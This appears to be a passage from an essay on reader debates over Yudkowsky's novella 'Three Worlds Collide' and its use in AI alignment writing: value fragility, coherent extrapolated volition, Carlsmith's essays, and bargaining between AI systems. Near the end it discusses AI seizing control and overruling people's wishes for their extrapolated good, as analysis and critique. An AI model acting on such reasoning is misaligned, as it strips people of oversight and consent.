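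This doesn't undermine the story's metaethics, which requires only that a species could reason well, know the facts and still want something abhorrent. The pebble-sorters would do as an example. But the story is poor evidence about what real aliens would be like, because nobody can estimate how common something is from an example a writer invented for the purpose. Shulman objected on these grounds that very improbable creatures make bad warnings about how precious human values are. But he shared the pessimism behind the warning. He thought moralities at least as abhorrent as the Babyeaters' probably guide a large share of evolved civilizations, perhaps most of them, and he wished Yudkowsky had picked one that was both more likely and worse. Yudkowsky invited him to name one, and added that he hadn't wanted the Babyeaters to be completely evil because readers would then have found it too easy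 to choose a side.

### Why many readers preferred the Normal Ending

Readers found the Superhappies harder to reject. Yudkowsky told readers of the seventh part that he had made them as nice as aliens could be while remaining "utterly alien and irrevocably opposed to human values". He had noticed that some readers agreed with them. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the fan-edited wiki All The Tropes, describes a preference for the Normal Ending as one of the most common reactions to the story. Nobody seems to have counted the reactions, and people who comment on a rationality blog or write for a fan wiki are not a representative sample of readers.

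The wiki's anonymous essayist suspects that Yudkowsky was arguing against wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. People recoil from that life because a wirehead has no friends, makes nothing and discovers nothing. But the Superhappies have friends, create things, and came to the nova out of curiosity, as the humans did. It may be better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied pig, but the essayist finds it much harder to defend choosing the life of a dissatisfied Socrates over that of a satisfied Archimedes.

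Another reader, Tyrrell, would have refused the Superhappies' changes if they were simply offered, but did not think avoiding them justified killing fifteen billion people. Someone asked how many humans lived elsewhere. Tyrrell doubted that the number mattered, because the badness of doing something to more and more people might approach a limit.

Grant, another reader, replied that humanity might number fifteen trillion, so more people might kill themselves under the Superhappies' terms than died at Huygens. If a quarter of all humans killed themselves, the same share as on the ship, the settlement would lead to more deaths than the explosion if there were more than 60 billion humans. But one crew is a poor guide to a whole species, and Yudkowsky never gives the total population.

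Defenders of the True Ending had to work out for themselves what the Superhappies would do to people. HughRistik, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, doubted that anyone could remove pain from a human brain without changing the rest. The first attempt would probably make people insane, though happy. The Superhappies would then have to stabilize them without a model to copy, since no sane human has ever been unable to suffer. People without shame or guilt would also behave worse, so the Superhappies would have to remove their aggression too. Each repair would require another, and the Superhappies would copy their own psychology whenever they did not know what to do. The result would be something like a Superhappy with a few token human values.

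HughRistik thought this justified the crew's resistance, but complained that Yudkowsky had left it out, which made the crew look closed-minded and trigger-happy. He proposed a second part to the Normal Ending showing the damage. Another reader suggested that followers of the blog were especially likely to miss the danger because they had already thought about ways to reduce suffering while letting people develop properly, and assumed the Superhappies had the same plan.

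Readers disagreed partly about values and partly about what would happen. Psy-Kosh, who preferred the Normal Ending, accepted the deal only if the changes worked as advertised and did not wreck the rest of the mind. HughRistik expected that they would wreck it. The story doesn't settle the matter, since the Superhappies are expert at biotechnology but still puzzled by humans.

Some readers would have disagreed even if they had expected the same results. One wrote that they had led a sheltered life, with no stitches and no broken heart, and did not feel deprived. Another thought human individuality was worth "practically any number of lives", and said they had woken up screaming from a dream about the story.

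Disagreements like this are awkward for Yudkowsky, because if "right" refers to what human moral reasoning tracks, it matters whether all humans are tracking the same thing. The question had already come up in the comments on the first part. Yudkowsky said he would rather have a universe full of paperclips than one with Babyeaters in it, provided nothing among the paperclips could feel. Shulman preferred the universe with Babyeaters. Richard Hollerith asked whether Yudkowsky would also prefer a universe that had collapsed into giant black holes, and was horrified when Yudkowsky said yes. Hollerith argued that suffering passes, but the black holes would destroy every possibility for good. A commenter called Unknown, who agreed with Hollerith about the black holes, concluded that human morality was less unified than Yudkowsky believed.

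In reply, Yudkowsky looked past what people say now to what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. He put the chance at 95% that Hollerith would change his mind under a substantial fraction of the reasonable ways to work that out, and at perhaps 80% that he would under most of them. Hollerith thought it absurd to make up such numbers. Nobody can test the estimates, and Yudkowsky himself allowed for exceptions. In a later exchange about people who still keep slaves, he said that he and they might differ so much, even after reflection, that the word "right" could not cover both sets of values.

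### Fiction as a moral argument

In a comment on the epilogue, Robin Hanson (2009) objected that people hold inconsistent moral beliefs and don't like to admit it, so an author can shift their views by choosing which dilemmas they consider and in what order. He assumed that Yudkowsky had chosen his dilemmas to lead readers towards his own beliefs, and saw no reason to think those beliefs better than any other storyteller's. He would rather read philosophers who argue explicitly. An anonymous reader said the story had brought them closer to Yudkowsky's views, and that this shift seemed to be "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality".

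Yudkowsky replied that he had published the explicit arguments first and had given the Superhappies the best case he could. The rest of his defence follows from his metaethics. If sympathy is part of human moral judgement, a story that arouses sympathy partly serves as a moral argument. He called *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel about American slavery, a valid argument as well as a powerful one. He thought it might be the only argument that could persuade some people, because without sympathy they would see only a good profit on something they owned.

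Yudkowsky accepted that fiction can mislead. If slaves had had no feelings, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* would have deceived everyone it moved. But he thought abstract argument was easier to abuse. Anyone can assert that slavery is good for slaves, but it would be hard to write a believable story in which it is.

Stories are also bad at conveying large numbers. Yudkowsky's example was a thought experiment in which you must choose between torturing one person and putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Stuart Armstrong had argued against the torture by writing a short story about the victim. Yudkowsky answered that a fair reply would need one story for every speck, and tried to send the mailing list about a thousand lines reading "DUST SPECK", but the software stopped him. Similarly, readers of the True Ending can picture a ship that waited too long for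 one last child, but not fifteen billion deaths or all the people whom the Superhappies would have changed.

A commenter called Yvain argued that sympathy for a policy's victims doesn't show that the policy is wrong. Yvain said a novel about a girl who dies of sweatshop injuries would be just as moving as Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, but the case for sweatshops is harder to put into a novel. Yvain later conceded that fiction can make one good point vividly, but worried that readers would then neglect other points. Hanson doubted that Stowe's novel had persuaded many slaveholders. He suspected that readers mainly learned from such books which way fashionable opinion was moving.

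These doubts do little harm to the metaethics, because Yudkowsky had argued for it separately and the Babyeaters mostly help people imagine it. They do more damage to the True Ending. One reader thought Yudkowsky had argued the Superhappies' case well but then given them a dull ending and saved the clever ideas for the True Ending. Tyrrell asked why escaping the Superhappies should be worth fifteen billion deaths at Huygens but not worth destroying Earth and scattering the colonies. He could find no argument for drawing the line there in the story or the earlier posts.

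## How writers on AI alignment have used the story

"Three Worlds Collide" has no AI in it, because AI never worked in its world. The story is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of building AI that pursues what people actually want, mainly because of the Superhappies. They are honest, they feel other species' pain as their own, and they offer to change themselves as well as humans. They are still a threat, because they have the power to act on their values, and those values leave out things that humans want to keep. Making them kinder wouldn't help, since kindness is why they want to remove human pain. An AI that cared about people but had a slightly wrong idea of what was good for them could be dangerous in the same way.

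### Fragility of value

Yudkowsky made the general argument in *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009, the day before the first part of the story appeared. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals.

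Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might want only the feelings that humans enjoy, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He says there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, though this isn't true of every value. He has also compared values to a phone number, since getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90% similar to the person you wanted.

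Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind might not find endless repetition pointless, because it would judge its goals by the goals it already has. Any efficient agent needs to explore for a while to find out what works, but it can then stick with the best option it has found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

He also answers people who think insisting on human values is narrow-minded. He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he argues that the wish for such variety is itself a human value, and that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to bring it about.

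The aliens don't fit the thesis of *Value is Fragile* very well. The Superhappies are conscious, curious and fond of one another, so they have none of the three defects Yudkowsky describes. Even the Babyeaters have science, poetry and loyalty. If the thesis is right, most minds that inherit nothing from human values would make a much duller universe than either species would. The story illustrates the weaker claim that a well-meaning agent with different values may take away something you would fight to keep. A reader can accept that claim and still think a Superhappy future would contain a great deal of good.

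The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the stronger claim in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He agrees with the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular ways for values to be "slightly different". The best general argument he has found is a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. Suppose an AI's values are close enough to the right ones that familiar options which score well by one set tend to score well by the other. A powerful AI would search a far larger range of options for the best by its own values. The two rankings may diverge somewhere in that range, and the option the AI ranks highest may then be no better by the right values than one picked at random.

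Among ordinary human lives, for example, the more pleasant ones often also contain friendship and achievement, so someone who chose between them by pleasure alone would often choose well. But if they could arrange matter in any way at all, the most pleasant arrangement might contain neither. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the two rankings diverge.

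### What humanity would want

If small errors can do so much harm, it would be reckless for programmers to write down a list of human values and hand it to a powerful AI. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Every human would count equally at the start, although the process could end in a decision to weigh people differently.

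The Superhappies' settlement instead blends the values that each species has now. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would work out whether humans would want to be rid of pain if they understood it much better, and it would leave out an alien species' values unless humans wanted to include them.

The proposal depends on people's wishes agreeing after enough thought. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with a life of simulated experiences inside a machine. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be "effectively, paperclippers" from Yudkowsky's point of view. Carlsmith also compares utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible with those who want as little suffering as possible. They are very similar people and agree about most everyday questions, but given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe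 with bliss and the second would empty it. Many human desires are also partial. For example, Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally.

Carlsmith calls the belief that humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks that a great many people would bring about something far better than paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that people are as dangerous to one another as a paperclip-maker would be. Many readers of the story sided with the Superhappies, which is slight evidence for his worry that humans might not converge. But they were reacting to a novella, and Yudkowsky has in mind a much deeper kind of reflection.

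A reader of the fifth part had noticed that people who expect their values to lose out have a reason to fight first, as the crew of the *Impossible* does at Huygens. This could also happen among humans if someone announced an AI that would act on everybody's combined wishes, because a minority that expected the result to go against it might sabotage the project or hurry to build its own AI. Carlsmith accepts that the question "aligned with whom?" can divide people and encourage a race. He reports that Yudkowsky's allies lose patience with the question and compare it to fighting over a poisoned banana, since an AI that kills everyone will serve nobody's values. That is a good answer until somebody learns how to align a powerful AI, at which point people would have a reason to fight over whose values it serves.

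### What later writers took from the story

Writers on AI alignment know the story and expect their readers to know it. They mostly use it to make an idea memorable, and nobody seems to have based research on it.

Carlsmith uses the story in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, a January 2024 essay in his series on control and the fear of alien minds. He uses "deep atheist" for someone who doesn't believe in a benevolent God and also refuses to assume that nature, tradition or intelligence will turn out to be good, and he takes Yudkowsky as the model. He presents the Babyeaters as Yudkowsky's version of the old argument that the suffering of children counts against God's goodness.

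Carlsmith then turns to real animals, such as wasp larvae that eat their way out of living caterpillars, old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out, and a mother crab that eats her own young. He also checked the insect study that Yudkowsky had cited.

Real animals are enough to show that nature is cruel. Unlike a wasp, the Babyeaters are intelligent, have thought about what they do, and approve of it. Carlsmith's deep atheist needs such minds to be possible in order to get from distrusting nature to distrusting AI, since a person might otherwise hope that any sufficiently clever mind would reason its way to kindness. An invented species can help readers picture that hope failing, but it isn't evidence that the hope would fail.

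In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith worries about where this distrust leads. If every capable agent has reason to seek power to advance its values, then an AI that seizes control is doing what humans would do in its place, and people can object only that its values are wrong. He thinks we should keep our ordinary suspicion of anyone who wants that much control, and he points to Stalin and to the traditions of pluralism and checks and balances that people built partly in response to such rulers. The True Ending, in which a handful of officers sacrifice Huygens to keep human values in charge of humanity, would have illustrated his point just as well.

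Another writer on alignment used the story's aliens as a point of comparison when guessing how good the future would be, by human standards, if various kinds of mind controlled it. This writer recommended the story because its aliens are not the "humans in funny suits" of most science fiction, and supposed that many real aliens would be about as strange. The writer thought some species might turn galaxies into something worthless and others might make neighbours that humans would be glad to have, with more species closer to the good neighbours. Aliens who share some of our concerns could also create a worse future than indifferent ones, because a species that cares about conscious minds is more likely to fill its worlds with them, whether happy or miserable.

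The same writer expected an AI built with anything like present methods to do much worse than a random alien species, because evolution gives aliens more in common with humans than training gives AI. If so, the story understates the danger from AI. The writer also expected little war between aliens and humans who had aligned AI, since both sides would have reached the limits of technology before they met. Yudkowsky's plot, however, requires a meeting between species whose technology is centuries apart.

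Anthony DiGiovanni works on conflict between AI systems, a problem close to the one Akon faces. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he borrows Yudkowsky's idea of a "true" Prisoner's Dilemma and asks the reader to imagine him as an amoral alien, though he doesn't mention the story. He thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is often the wrong model. Its players agree on which outcome they would like to reach together and only need a way to trust each other. In a bargain, each side may hold out for a different deal, even though both would prefer either deal to a fight. This makes bargaining more like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

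A popular solution is to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. This works if the other side adjusts its demands to yours. But you chose your policy without seeing theirs so that they couldn't exploit you, and they may have chosen a greedy one for the same reason.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way for two sides with different ideas of fairness to avoid a fight. Each begins with the deal it considers fair and then lists others that are progressively worse for both, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), with its own payoff first. Neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness, and unless one side's idea is badly skewed, they should reach a deal that both prefer to war. DiGiovanni replies that a hostile AI might refuse to take part. If it expects its opponent to back down anyway, it won't want a procedure that makes disagreement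 less dangerous, because the opponent could then risk asking for more.

He still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think their intelligence guarantees it. This weakens one reader's suggestion that more rational humans and Superhappies would have found terms that both preferred to the destruction of Huygens. They might have agreed that such terms existed and still fought over which to adopt.

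### Newer parables

Yudkowsky still uses aliens to argue about AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a parable about intelligent aliens who care intensely about the exact number of stones in their nests. They write that few powerful AIs would choose a future "full of happy, free people", just as few species would choose a civilization in which every home held a large prime number of stones. These aliens are closer to the pebble-sorters of 2008 than to the Babyeaters. They have no victims to rescue, so readers can think about how many different things a mind might want without also deciding whether to start a war.

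A reader who quoted the passage in LessWrong's *IABIED misc discussion thread* (2025) thought it claimed too much, because a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but that doesn't show that people who aim at it will miss. Another reader replied that everything then depends on whether anyone can steer an AI towards the target, which is an engineering question that a parable can't settle. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained more broadly that the book offers vague theoretical arguments and "lengthy parables and analogies" where readers would expect evidence.

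Ozymandias's May 2026 short story *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* comes closer to the Normal Ending. A girl of six and a half describes an approaching wave that will turn everything it reaches into hedonium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. She looks forward to candy for dinner and a mermaid toy, and she doesn't understand why her mother holds her so tightly.

The comments on LessWrong repeated many of the points that Yudkowsky's readers had made in 2009. One commenter thought that a universe of perfect experience would be better than one full of separate people with wonderful lives, but that nobody had the right to convert people by force. Another replied that nature had already programmed everyone, without asking, to cling to life and have children, so a refusal was no freer than a forced conversion. In the story, the Lady 3rd similarly argued that human children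 never chose their pain. The second commenter would have let living beings refuse if free will were real and the wave converted everyone created later, but would still have opposed the wave because the universe might have some purpose besides well-being.

A third commenter thought that a wise enough agent could be right to overrule foolish people, as a parent might make a child's dangerous tree house safe, but considered it a bad sign that nobody had been asked to consent to the wave. Someone else suggested that the ethical course might be to satisfy the preferences people would have after ideal reflection, even if they now wish otherwise. This is very close to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky devised to protect what humans care about, but here it is used to justify converting humans by force. The Superhappies could use the same justification, and anyone who wanted to resist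 them would need some reason to believe that people who knew more would still choose to keep their pain.
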